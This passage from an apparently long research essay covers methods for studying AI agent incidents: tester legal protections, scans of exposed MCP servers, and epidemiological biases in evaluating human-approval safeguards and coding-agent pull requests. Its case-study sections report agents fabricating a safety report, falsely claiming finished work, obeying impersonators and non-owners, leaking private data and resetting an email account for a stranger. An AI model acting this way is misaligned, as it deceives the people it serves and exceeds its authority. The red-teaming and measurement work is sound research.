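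Agents make this problem worse because their work involves so many systems and people outside the company's control. The software company can authorise an attack on its own agent, but not on the provider's servers or on a stranger the agent might email. Testing a copy of the system with invented outside contacts avoids much of this difficulty.

Researchers who test without an invitation have weaker legal protection. CyberScoop reports that the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers. The department could change this policy, and the policy does not prevent private lawsuits or prosecutions under state law. It may also not cover studies that are not clearly security research, such as a study of whether an agent lies to its customers.

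Copyright law can also cause trouble, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical locks on protected works. According to Alger (2024), the US Copyright Office has said that common AI research techniques do not violate Section 1201. A separate exemption covers good-faith security research, but it needs regular renewal. *Policy Pulse* (2026) listed an August 2026 deadline for petitions.

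Companies can remove some of the risk themselves. MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* quotes researchers who found that AI companies' terms of service discourage good-faith safety testing. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding flaws, launched a standard set of promises that companies can make to good-faith testers (SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026)). These promises bind only the companies that make them. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to protect independent AI safety research. Latvia consulted in August 2026 on legal protection for security researchers.

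### Counting exposed tool servers

Some researchers look for weaknesses across the whole internet instead of visiting one company. They often search for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data. An agent might use one MCP server to search a customer database and another to send email.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, took their sampling frame of 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They sent each address the greeting that normally starts an MCP connection, and 7,973 responded like live tool servers. Manual checks of 100 of these found one false match. Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (41%) let anyone use their tools without a password or other credentials.

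That figure counts servers that were open, not servers that were misused. An open server may be meant to offer public information, hold nothing valuable, or have no agents connected to it. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without apparent sensitive data. However, one that its owner had intended for internal use exposed more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. This shows that dangerous exposure happens, but harm would also require someone to find the server and misuse the records, which a scan can't detect.

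The count also differs from the number of companies or separate services. Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at 1,118 of the servers and removed 387 as redundant, for example because one service ran at several addresses. If the same share of all 7,973 were redundant, about 5,200 would remain. The scan missed servers on private networks and employees' own computers, where agents do much of their work for companies.

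A different frame can give a very different number. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources in July 2026 and confirmed 640 servers, although one internet search engine had identified more than 21,000 by May. Of 464 servers confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Padilla sees this as a sign of hasty deployment, though some servers may have moved or started blocking the scan. Either way, a list built over a month will include many servers that were never online at the same time.

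Researchers can avoid contacting servers by scanning their published code. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers in a public registry and describes its findings as "risk indicators" rather than verified exploits. About half of the servers had no stars, the bookmarks that users give to projects they like, so many may have few users or none.

Testing can introduce more selection bias. Zhou and colleagues tested the login systems of 119 servers and found at least one flaw in every one, but they had excluded another 316 because strict company access controls blocked testing. The 100% rate therefore applies only to servers that outsiders could access well enough to test, and flaws may be less common among the better-protected ones.

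### An engineer's account of eight database failures

A participant observer studies work while also doing it. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes eight database failures over ten days at a large technology company that sends marketing messages. Pinto worked there and directed the coding agent, Claude Code, as part of the job. Most of the agent's calls went to a DeepSeek model, and a minority to Claude Opus. The agent was asked to repair these database failures, so most would not count as incidents of harmful or unauthorised agent behaviour.

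The study covers 27 sessions and about 3,000 tool calls. Pinto compared the transcripts with the history of code changes and the company's release records. If the agent announced a cause and a later change reversed its repair, the transcript and the code history together showed that the first diagnosis had been wrong.

Five of the eight failures arose only when many operations ran at once, and the agent's first diagnosis was wrong in all five. It usually released a fix, found that the problem continued and tried again. In one case it rejected six explanations before finding the right one. One of its fixes introduced a new bug. It eventually reached the right diagnosis in all eight cases, but in one of them the team fixed only the symptom during the study.

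Pinto concludes that the agent was limited mainly by its access to information about the live system. For example, the database server's log contained a full report on one failure, but the agent could see only a shortened copy. Insiders are well placed to notice this kind of gap. Pinto also knew that only two of the five developers labelled changes they had made with AI, so the share of changes with that label, 29%, understated the agent's role.

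The evidence that access mattered more than reasoning is weak. Missing access contributed to all five difficult cases and reasoning errors contributed to four, so judging one case differently could erase the difference. Pinto classified the cases alone and had also written the agent's instructions. Having a colleague classify the transcripts independently would have been a useful check and taken little effort.

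Pinto acknowledges these limits, and adds that another AI coding agent wrote the first version of the software, so it may have had unusually many bugs. The study shows in detail how an agent can go wrong when it lacks information, but not how often this happens at other companies, or even in another month at this one.

### Shops run by agents

Andon Labs, which builds businesses run by AI agents, both runs and studies its deployments. Its *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with more than 500 users and six models. The agents chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people restocked the machines and approved purchases.

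Staff read nearly all the customer conversations. Other AI models checked short, overlapping stretches of the agents' activity as it happened, and another model periodically searched the longer history for problems that a short stretch would not reveal. Andon also gave the agents a place to write notes, told them nobody else could read the notes, and then monitored them. This setup goes beyond observation because it creates a situation to see what the agents will do.

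One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Another was asked for a safety inspection report that did not exist and invented one, with findings and a link. Someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but the sale did not go through because a human had to approve the purchase. Andon Labs saw no agent refuse to be shut down.

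These examples are good evidence that agents with real customers can fabricate documents and make absurd deals. They don't show how often this happens, because the report doesn't include the number of conversations or attempted tricks. Andon also chose which cases to publish, and in *AI misbehaviour in the wild from Andon Labs' Safety Report* it promised to keep sharing "alarming incidents". At each site, people typically tried to fool the agent several times a day, which Andon acknowledges may have made the setting less realistic.

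The amount of testing also changed over time. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shops in its offices did better after the company and Andon introduced newer models, better tools and new instructions. But staff had grown tired of pressing the agent for deals, so the agent would probably have given away less even without those improvements. When attempts to trick it became rarer, Anthropic brought in Wall Street Journal reporters, who found new ways to get things for free.

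After a second agent took over as the shop's chief executive, discounts fell by about 80%, but that agent also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. A study that counted only discounts would have greatly overstated the improvement.

By June 2026 Andon's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, doubted that people could run the vending machine much better. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports that about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tried another of Andon's agents. The agent refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter, but it lost track of orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. An agent that does well with familiar customers and one kind of task may not keep doing well when either changes.

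### Twenty researchers and six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues deliberately looked for failures. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents built on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated cloud machine and could run commands, send email and talk to people on a chat server.

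The researchers tried impersonation, social pressure and misleading documents, among other methods. They describe eleven cases, in which agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information or reported finishing work they had not done. In one, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its email account instead. It lost access to its mail and did not properly check that the secret was gone.

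Shapira and colleagues published logs of the conversations, so readers can check what happened. They aimed to show that serious weaknesses exist, which takes only one example, and did not try to estimate failure rates. The reset email account disproves any claim that these agents never take destructive action for a stranger, however many similar requests they refused.

The same design makes the study a poor guide to ordinary companies. The agents had broader permissions than OpenClaw's defaults, and the researchers ignored OpenClaw's advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. Even if every attempt were counted, the success rate would apply only to these researchers and this set-up. An agent in an ordinary company might face far fewer attackers, or more persistent ones.

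Security auditors face the same limit when they choose the targets most likely to fail. Suppose an auditor tests the ten riskiest-looking of a company's 100 deployments and finds a serious weakness in eight. The company should fix those eight, but anywhere from 8 to 98 of its deployments could have such a weakness. Testing a few more deployments at random would narrow that range. Because incidents cluster within companies, researchers would still learn little about other companies.

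## Why simple comparisons between deployments mislead

A company that has found incidents in its agents' work could try to prevent more by having a person read each proposed command and allow or refuse it before the agent acts. To learn whether this reduces unauthorised actions, researchers could compare runs that had approval with runs that didn't, but this easy comparison can give the opposite of the right answer.

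In the invented figures below, a run is high-stakes if the agent can change a live system or customers' data. Rates are incidents per 10,000 runs.

| | Runs with approval | Incidents | Rate | Runs without approval | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 90,000 | 180 | 20 | 10,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Low-stakes | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 90,000 | 18 | 2 |
| Total | 100,000 | 181 | 18.1 | 100,000 | 58 | 5.8 |

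Approval halves the incident rate in both high-stakes and low-stakes work. But the runs with approval have 181 incidents and the runs without it have 58, so the bottom row alone would suggest that approval tripled incidents. This happens because the companies in this example require approval mainly where an agent could do damage. High-stakes runs go wrong 20 times as often as low-stakes ones, and they make up 90% of the runs with approval but only 10% of the runs without it.

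Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. Doctors give a drug to people who need it, so the people who take it are often sicker than those who don't. Olli Miettinen argued in *The Need for Randomization in the Study of Intended Effects* (1983) that the problem is especially bad when studying a treatment's intended effects, because the reason for prescribing it also predicts how the patient will do. Approval requirements raise the same problem, since companies impose them where they expect trouble.

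### Giving both groups the same mix of work

If researchers know which runs were high-stakes, they can calculate what each group's rate would have been with the same mix of work. This is standardisation:

standardised rate = (share of high-stakes runs × high-stakes rate) + (share of low-stakes runs × low-stakes rate)

Half of the 200,000 runs are high-stakes. With that mix, the rate is 10.5 per 10,000 with approval (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1) and 21 without it (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 2). The risk ratio, the rate with approval divided by the rate without it, is 0.5.

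Any other mix would give the same ratio here, but the number of incidents prevented would differ. Removing approval from the runs that have it would cause 181 more incidents, while adding it to the runs that lack it would prevent only 29. A company with a limited number of reviewers needs those two figures more than the ratio.

Standardisation also depends heavily on the rare combinations. Only 10,000 high-stakes runs went ahead without approval, and their 40 incidents account for nearly all of the standardised rate of 21. Even if runs were independent, the 95% range for the ratio would be about 0.36 to 0.70. If the companies had required approval for every high-stakes run, the researchers would have had no comparison runs and could only have guessed what would have happened without approval.

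### When researchers measure the stakes badly

Real logs don't record the stakes of each run. Suppose a language model labels each run as high-stakes or low-stakes, with the same error rate in all four groups, and the researchers then standardise using its labels.

| Labels that are correct | Risk ratio after standardising |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.6 |
| 95% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 1.3 |
| 80% | 2.0 |
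| 50% (guessing) | 3.1 |

Even when 90% of the labels are correct, approval still appears to cause harm. The model labels 18,000 of the runs with approval as low-stakes, but half of those are actually high-stakes. Among the runs without approval that it labels low-stakes, only about 1% are high-stakes, so researchers who compare the two groups are not comparing jobs with similar stakes.

A model's risk ratings, like those in Anthropic's autonomy study, might be good enough to describe what agents do, but researchers studying approval would need to check them against the transcripts. The ratings should also be based only on what the company knew before the run began, because a reviewer who has read about a deleted database is likely to call the run high-stakes even if nobody would have called it that in advance.

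### Incidents that approval makes visible

Detection bias arises when one group's incidents are more likely to be recorded than another's. Suppose approval halves the true incident rate, from 20 to 10 per 100,000 runs. Staff who check each action record 90% of incidents, but only 30% are recorded when nobody checks. The records then show 9 incidents per 100,000 runs with approval and 6 without it. Standardising by stakes would not help, because the counts are wrong.

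In a medical example from *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016), if doctors look harder for breast cancer in women who take hormones, they will diagnose more of it in those women even if the hormones are harmless. But researchers can also blame detection too readily. In 1978 Ralph Horwitz and Alvan Feinstein argued that detection bias greatly exaggerated the link between oestrogen and cancer of the womb lining, because oestrogen causes bleeding, which leads to tests. Later research confirmed that oestrogen taken alone does cause this cancer.

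Researchers can measure the difference in detection by running the same detector on both groups' transcripts, leaving out incidents that only staff reported, and hiding the approval records from the reviewers who confirm each case.

Approval can also change what counts as unauthorised. If a programmer clicks "allow" without reading and the agent deletes the only backup, a case definition that accepts any click as permission would count the deletion as authorised. Approval would then look almost perfect. Reviewers should instead judge the action against the task and the company's policy. They should also keep refused proposals separate, like other blocked attempts.

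### Deployments that closed before the study

Pan and colleagues' survey could describe only agents that were still in use. This survivorship bias can also hide a safeguard's benefit when deployments are compared, because the safeguard affects which deployments last.

Imagine 100 deployments with approval and 100 without, all equally busy. In each group, 20 have risky jobs. Without approval, the risky deployments have 50 incidents per 10,000 runs and the others have 5, for an average of 14. Approval halves both rates, so the average with approval is 7. Before the study begins, companies shut down all 20 risky deployments that lack approval but keep the 20 that have it because the damage is tolerable. The researchers find a rate of 7 with approval and 5 without.

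Studies of hormone therapy may have missed an early danger because they compared current users with women who had never used it. Hernán and Robins explain that estrogen plus progestin raised the risk of heart disease soon after women started taking it. Many of the current users had already taken it for years without harm. For the same reason, a study of agents needs to follow each deployment from its first day, even if that was before the study began.

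### Human help and the Codex effect

Deployments that differ in whether a person must approve the agent's actions usually differ in other ways too. A company that requires approval may also use a different model, give its agents fewer tools and employ more cautious staff, and users tend to approve fewer actions by hand as they gain experience. Studies of pull requests show how badly these other differences can distort a comparison. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which someone then accepts (merges) or rejects.

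*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, drawn from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. Some of the pull requests had a "Co-Authored-By" line, which the researchers took as a sign that a person had worked on the change. The merge rate was 53.8% with the line and 79.8% without it, which makes it look as if human help made the work worse.

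One product accounted for most of that gap. OpenAI's Codex had opened 65% of the pull requests. About 83% of those were merged, and hardly any included the line. For GitHub's Copilot and Cognition's Devin, pull requests with the line had merge rates 41 and 34 percentage points higher, respectively, than those without it. This reversal is the Simpson's paradox of the title, and it also occurs in the approval example.

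The new gaps were not reliable either. When the researchers compared pull requests within the same repository, Devin's gap shrank to 1.6 points. Copilot's gap stayed large until they also excluded pull requests with only one commit (a saved set of changes), which reduced it to 4.8 points. More than half of Copilot's pull requests without the line had been unfinished drafts. But the exclusion left only 38 Copilot pull requests without the line, too few to detect an effect smaller than about 22 points.

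Adjusting for the number of commits may also have removed a real effect. People who help an agent often add commits, so the number of commits is partly a result of human help, and adjusting for a result of the thing under study can hide its effect. For the same reason, a study of approval can adjust for the stakes of a job but should be wary of adjusting for how many actions the agent took, since refusals may change that number.

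*Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a larger follow-up, covered 71,677 pull requests from six agents. Those with the line did 21.8 points worse overall, but 23.7 points better without Codex. Once the researchers adjusted for the agent, the task, the size of the change and the repository's earlier activity, the estimates ranged from −1.3 to +1.7 points, and none differed clearly from zero. The follow-up also treated the line more cautiously, because agents can insert it themselves.

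The follow-up also used the names on the commits as a sign of who did the work. Codex had 35,498 pull requests under apparently human names and 10 under a bot's. Codex works through the account of the developer who starts it, so a human name may be weak evidence of who wrote the code. The researchers left Codex out of that analysis because ten bot-named pull requests were too few for a useful comparison.

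### Which coding agent is best?

Comparisons between agents have the same difficulties. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,156 pull requests from AIDev. Overall, Codex had the highest acceptance rate (77.9%) and Devin had the lowest (61.6%), but the ranking changed with the type of task. Codex still led on bug fixes (83.0%), but Claude Code led on documentation (92.3%) and new features (72.6%). Cursor led on tests (77.8%), where Devin (64.7%) also did better than Codex (59.6%).

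Some of these leads are weakly supported. Claude Code had only about 13 documentation pull requests, and one more rejection would have cut its acceptance rate to 85%. Pinna and colleagues made 64 pairwise comparisons of agents on the same type of task. Only six passed their strict statistical test. Five of those six were about bug fixes, and none involved Claude Code.

Which pull requests a study included mattered at least as much as the type of task. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used 33,549 of the 33,596 pull requests in the same part of AIDev, leaving out only two rare types of task. Codex led on nearly every type of task, and on tests it beat Devin by 84% to 50%. Pinna and colleagues had kept only closed pull requests that came from projects with certain licences and had received a review or comment from someone other than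 their creator. These filters left 2,252 of Devin's 4,827 pull requests but only 2,002 of Codex's 21,799. According to Rahman and colleagues, 98.2% of Codex's pull requests had no review comments.

Neither selection is obviously right. The full data include many changes that a developer may have merged without reviewing them closely. The filtered data include only the Codex changes that somebody chose to discuss, which may have been unusually difficult or bad.

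Standardising Rahman and colleagues' figures to give every agent the same mix of tasks, as in the approval example, changes each overall rate by less than one percentage point, so differences in task mix explain very little of the ranking in the full data. The repositories seem to matter much more. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to be merged or closed, even after adjusting for the agent and the change.

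*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) accounts for differences between repositories with a statistical model that gives each one its own baseline merge rate. The model also adjusts for how early or late in the agent's time at the repository each pull request arrived, but not for the type of task. The table compares the model's estimates for each agent with the simple share of its pull requests that were merged, which is calculated only from repositories with at least two pull requests from that agent.

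| Agent | Share merged | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 90.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 79.1% | 84.3% |
| Copilot | 70.3% | 59.6% |
| Cursor | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| Devin | 37.7% | 43.0% |

Claude Code overtakes Codex, and Cursor overtakes Copilot, when the agents are ranked by the model's estimates instead of by simple share. The simple share counts every pull request equally, so a few busy repositories that accept almost everything can dominate it. The model's estimates are for a repository with a typical baseline. Claude Code's estimate is uncertain because it had only 191 pull requests in 22 such repositories.

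Merge rates also depend on when an agent opens its pull requests, and adjusting for tasks or repositories wouldn't correct for this. LogicStar, which tracks agents' pull requests, points out that Copilot opens a draft before anyone has approved its work, while Codex opens a pull request only after a person has approved it. Suppose the two agents are equally good, and each does 50 of 100 tasks well. If Copilot publishes all 100 attempts and maintainers merge the good ones, its merge rate is 50%. If Codex's users discard 40 bad attempts first, maintainers see 60 and merge 50, for a rate of 83%.

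### Writing down the experiment first

Hernán and Robins advise researchers who cannot run an experiment to describe the one they would have run, which they call the target trial, and then to imitate each part of it with the available records. For the question about approval, the trial might look like this:

1. Every deployment of a coding agent is eligible on the day it first gets permission to change a live system.
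2. In one condition, a named employee must allow each action that changes a file, a database or a permission. In the other, the agent acts without asking. The company is meant to keep to its condition for 90 days.
3. The trial would assign the conditions at random. In the records the company chose, so the researchers adjust for whatever influenced its choice, such as the stakes, the product and model, the agent's permissions and the team's experience. They measure all of these as they stood on the first day.
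4. Follow-up starts on the day the deployment becomes eligible and its approval setting takes effect. It ends at the first incident, on closure or after 90 days.
5. The outcome is a completed unauthorised action. The same detector searches both groups, and reviewers who cannot see the approval setting confirm each case.
6. The main analysis compares deployments by their setting on the first day, standardises them to the same mix, and allows for the fact that deployments in one company tend to go wrong together.

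Step 6 keeps a deployment in the approval group even if its users switch approval off after a week. This measures the effect of a company introducing the rule, which is usually what managers need to know. Researchers may also want to know the effect of keeping approval on. That is harder to estimate because people probably switch it off when the work seems safe. Researchers would have to stop following each deployment when its setting changed and adjust for the reasons behind the change.

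Writing the trial down also exposes vague questions. "Human approval" could mean a security engineer who reads every command or a programmer who approves fifty prompts in a morning without reading them closely. If the records don't show which one happened, the result will average the effects of two very different safeguards.

Fu (2023), in *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data*, stresses that target trial emulation does not solve confounding by itself, since researchers still have to measure the confounders and adjust for them. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, thinks that even the word "emulation" makes the method sound too much like a randomised trial. When confounding is intractable, Pearce (2023), in *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies*, prefers other observational designs.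 Comparing the same deployments before and after a rule change may sometimes be one such design.

### A clock that starts too early

A mistake in step 4 can make a useless safeguard look very effective. Suppose 1,000 deployments start without approval, and approval has no effect. Each month, 10% of the deployments that have not yet had an incident have their first one. After a month, companies introduce approval in a random half of the deployments still free of incidents.

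In the first month, 100 deployments have an incident, which leaves 900. Half of these get approval. Over the next two months, about 86 of the 450 deployments in each half have an incident.

A researcher who looks back after three months might classify each deployment by whether it ever had approval, and count incidents from the first day. The approval group then has 86 incidents in 450 deployments (19%). The other group has another 86 plus all 100 from the first month, or 186 in 550 deployments (34%). Approval therefore appears to prevent nearly half of the incidents.

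This is immortal time bias, because a deployment could enter the approval group only after a first month without an incident, so its risk during that month was zero by definition. Mitchell Gail described the problem in 1972 in studies of heart transplants, where patients had to live long enough to receive a heart. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which patients count as aspirin users only after their third prescription. If that takes at least a year, nobody in the aspirin group can have died in the first year.

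The researcher can avoid the bias here by starting follow-up after the first month for every deployment. Each group then has 86 incidents in 450 deployments. Epidemiologists call this a landmark analysis. It leaves out incidents in the first month, so its results apply only to deployments that have lasted at least a month.

Simple comparisons can also make approval requirements look less effective than they are, because companies often tighten the rules after something goes wrong. If a researcher labels a deployment "approved" because it required approval at the end of the year, the incident that led to the requirement is counted against it, even though the incident happened first.

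### Looking for effects that approval cannot have

Even a well-designed comparison may miss a confounder, which negative controls can help reveal. Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen set out the method for epidemiologists in *Negative Controls* (2010). *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* recounts a well-known example in which older people vaccinated against flu were less likely to go to hospital during the flu season. But the difference was almost the same before the season began, when there was no flu for the vaccine to prevent. The vaccinated people were apparently healthier to begin with.

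For approval, a similar control would be an outcome that the approval rule does not cover. If agents need approval only for actions that change something, they can still read files without asking, so researchers could count how often agents read files they had no permission to open. If deployments with approval have three times as many of these incidents as deployments without it, even after adjustment, the adjustment probably did not fully account for their riskier work.

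Researchers can also check for confounding by studying a rule that could not have caused the outcome. For example, some companies may require approval for payments even for agents that never make any. This rule cannot stop those agents from deleting files. If they still delete fewer files than agents without the rule, the likely reason is that careful companies adopt more rules of every kind.

With stronger assumptions, a negative control can correct an estimate as well as cast doubt on it. Suppose deployments with approval have twice as many unauthorised changes and three times as many unauthorised reads as deployments without it. If approval does not affect reads, and hidden confounding multiplies both kinds of incident equally, then approval reduces unauthorised changes by a third (2 / 3 = 0.67). This estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. A person approving changes may also notice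 a suspicious read and stop the agent, in which case reads are not a true negative control.

A negative control that shows no association doesn't prove that a study is free of bias. *Negative controls*, a review of the method's pitfalls, warns that two opposite biases can cancel out, and that an association in the control may come from something other than confounding, such as measurement error. Researchers should choose their controls and state which bias they expect before they see the results. Otherwise, they may keep only the controls that give the results they want.

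### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Researchers can also calculate how much confounding it would take to explain a result away. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this argument in 1959 to defend the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so they reasoned that if some hormone were the real cause, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

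The modern version takes into account both how unevenly the hidden factor is spread and how much it matters. If it is *a* times as common in one group as in the other, and it multiplies the incident rate by *b*, it can distort the risk ratio by at most

(*a* × *b*) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

In the example at the start, high-stakes work is 9 times as common among runs with approval and multiplies the rate by 20. The maximum distortion is therefore 180 / 28, or 6.4. Dividing the misleading ratio of 3.1 by 6.4 gives 0.49, close to the true ratio of 0.5.

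Usually nobody knows *a* and *b* for a factor that nobody measured. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (2017), Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed reporting the value at which the two, if equal, would be just large enough to explain the whole result. They called it the E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A ratio below 1 has to be inverted first, so the standardised result of 0.5 also has an E-value of 3.4. To explain that result away, a hidden factor such as well-trained staff would have to be 3.4 times as common in runs with approval as in other runs with the same stakes, and also cut the incident rate to less than a third. If either association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

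Researchers should also calculate the E-value for the end of the range closest to no effect, which here is 0.70 and gives an E-value of only 2.2. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that researchers can put an odds ratio straight into the formula when the outcome is rare, as most agent incidents are, but should take its square root first when the outcome is common, as merged pull requests are.

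Whether an E-value of 3.4 is reassuring depends on the subject. In many medical studies, few unmeasured factors would be that strong. In this example, the stakes of the work are much more strongly associated with both approval and incidents, so another factor of that size would not be surprising. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that people can misuse E-values, but they point to a sample of 69 papers without them, 52 of which apparently did not discuss unmeasured confounding. The E-value also covers only confounding. If staff record three times as many of the incidents that occur when they approve each action, approval can look harmful even without unmeasured confounding.

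## Using changes over time as natural experiments

Researchers who compare companies at a single moment can rarely be sure they have measured every important difference between the companies. They can avoid much of this confounding by following the same deployments before and after a change. The most useful changes are natural experiments, which nobody arranged for research and which happened for reasons unrelated to how the agents were behaving.

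A provider may replace the model behind thousands of deployments in one day, or change a default, as Anthropic did when it stopped making manual approval the starting mode on most Claude Code plans. A company may give an agent to one team in March and to another in June. Accidents can also serve as natural experiments, such as the November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which disrupted ChatGPT. According to *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), news coverage highlighted how strongly workers had come to rely on such tools.

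A before-and-after comparison can mislead when a company makes a change in response to recent incidents. Suppose its agents cause 6 incidents a month on average, and it introduces approval after a month with 12. The next month will probably be better even if approval does nothing, because the bad month was partly bad luck. An outage or a vendor's new default avoids this problem, since its date doesn't depend on the company's recent incidents.

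Sudden losses of access are usually short, though, and the results can be unstable. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) estimated that the output of Italian GitHub users fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of the same ban that found no significant overall effect, and an improvement among less experienced users. The effect of losing a tool that people have built their work around may also differ from the effect of adopting it.

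### Following one trend across a change

If a change reaches every deployment at once, researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. They can still use an interrupted time series, which compares the outcome after the change with a projection of its trend from before the change.

Suppose unauthorised actions start at 20 per 100,000 runs and fall by 0.2 a week as staff learn to write clearer instructions. In week 20 the company installs a monitor that has no effect. The rate averages about 18 in the first 20 weeks and about 14 in the next 20, so someone comparing only those averages would conclude that the monitor reduced unauthorised actions by 22%. An interrupted time series analysis would show that the rate kept falling by 0.2 a week, with no extra drop when the monitor was installed.

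The usual model, in the corrected form that Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) published, is

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*X* + β₃(*T* − *T*₀)*X*

*Y* is the outcome at time *T*, *T*₀ is the date of the change, and *X* is 0 before that date and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the trend before the change. β₂ measures any sudden jump at the change, and β₃ measures any change in the slope. In the example, β₁ is −0.2, and β₂ and β₃ are zero. If the rate had dropped to 12 in week 20 instead of the expected 16, β₂ would be −4.

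The key assumption is that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else affected the outcome at the same time. Researchers can check for other causes with a negative control, or by testing for a jump at dates when nothing happened. Lopez Bernal and colleagues stress that researchers should decide in advance whether they expect a jump, a new slope or both, so that they don't keep trying shapes until one fits. Neighbouring weeks also tend to resemble each other, and an analysis that ignores this will make the result look too certain.

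The Chinese chickenpox study *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures* had two interruptions. Monthly cases fell by 0.75 per 100,000 people when a second vaccine dose was introduced in July 2014, and by a further 1.36 in January 2020, when the city began public health measures. The model could estimate the effect of each change because they were five and a half years apart, whereas no regression could have separated the effects if both changes had come in the same month.

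### Subtracting the change in a comparison group

When only some deployments change, researchers can use the others to estimate what would have happened anyway. This is difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, in the changed group) − (after − before, in the unchanged group)

Suppose some teams get a new default that lets agents act without asking. The figures are incidents per 100,000 runs.

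| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with the new default | 12 | 15 | +3 |
| Teams with the old default | 8 | 10 | +2 |

The estimated effect is 3 − 2, or one extra incident per 100,000 runs. The first group was always worse than the second, but that gap cancels out as long as it stays constant.

The method depends on parallel trends, the assumption that without the new default both groups would have changed by the same amount. The estimate can depend on whether that change is measured in absolute or percentage terms. Both groups in the table rose by 25%, so if the researchers had assumed equal percentage changes, they would have estimated no effect. They should choose the scale before they see the results.

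Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in the months before the change. This makes it more plausible that they would have kept moving together without the change, but can't prove it. That assumption is untestable if everyone in the changed group switches at once, according to *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025), whereas staggered dates allow partial tests. If the gap between the groups was already growing steadily, *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes projecting that growth forward. For example, if the gap was 2, 3 and 4 in the three months before a change, it would be expected to reach 5 in the next month even if the change had no effect. This method still assumes that the earlier pattern would have continued.

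Staggered dates can also bias the traditional regression, which can use teams that have already changed as a comparison for teams that change later. If the effect on the early teams is still growing, subtracting their growth makes the effect on later teams look too small. Newer methods avoid this by using only teams that haven't changed yet to predict what would have happened without the change.

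A company could make a staggered rollout much more informative by randomizing the order in which teams get the agent. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that the standard difference-in-differences estimate of a weighted average effect is unbiased when the order is random. Every team still gets the agent, so managers may accept this more readily than a permanent control group.

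### What happened when projects adopted coding agents

The best-known application is *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025). It studies 806 open-source projects that added a configuration file for Cursor, an AI code editor, between January 2024 and March 2025. It matches them with 1,380 projects that had similar recent activity and the same main programming language but had not adopted Cursor. For all five outcomes, a test detected no difference in trends before adoption.

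*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied nearly the same design to agents that submit whole pull requests. It separated 401 projects with no earlier sign of an AI code editor, matched with 606 controls, from 117 that already used one, matched with 73.

| Outcome | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
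| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
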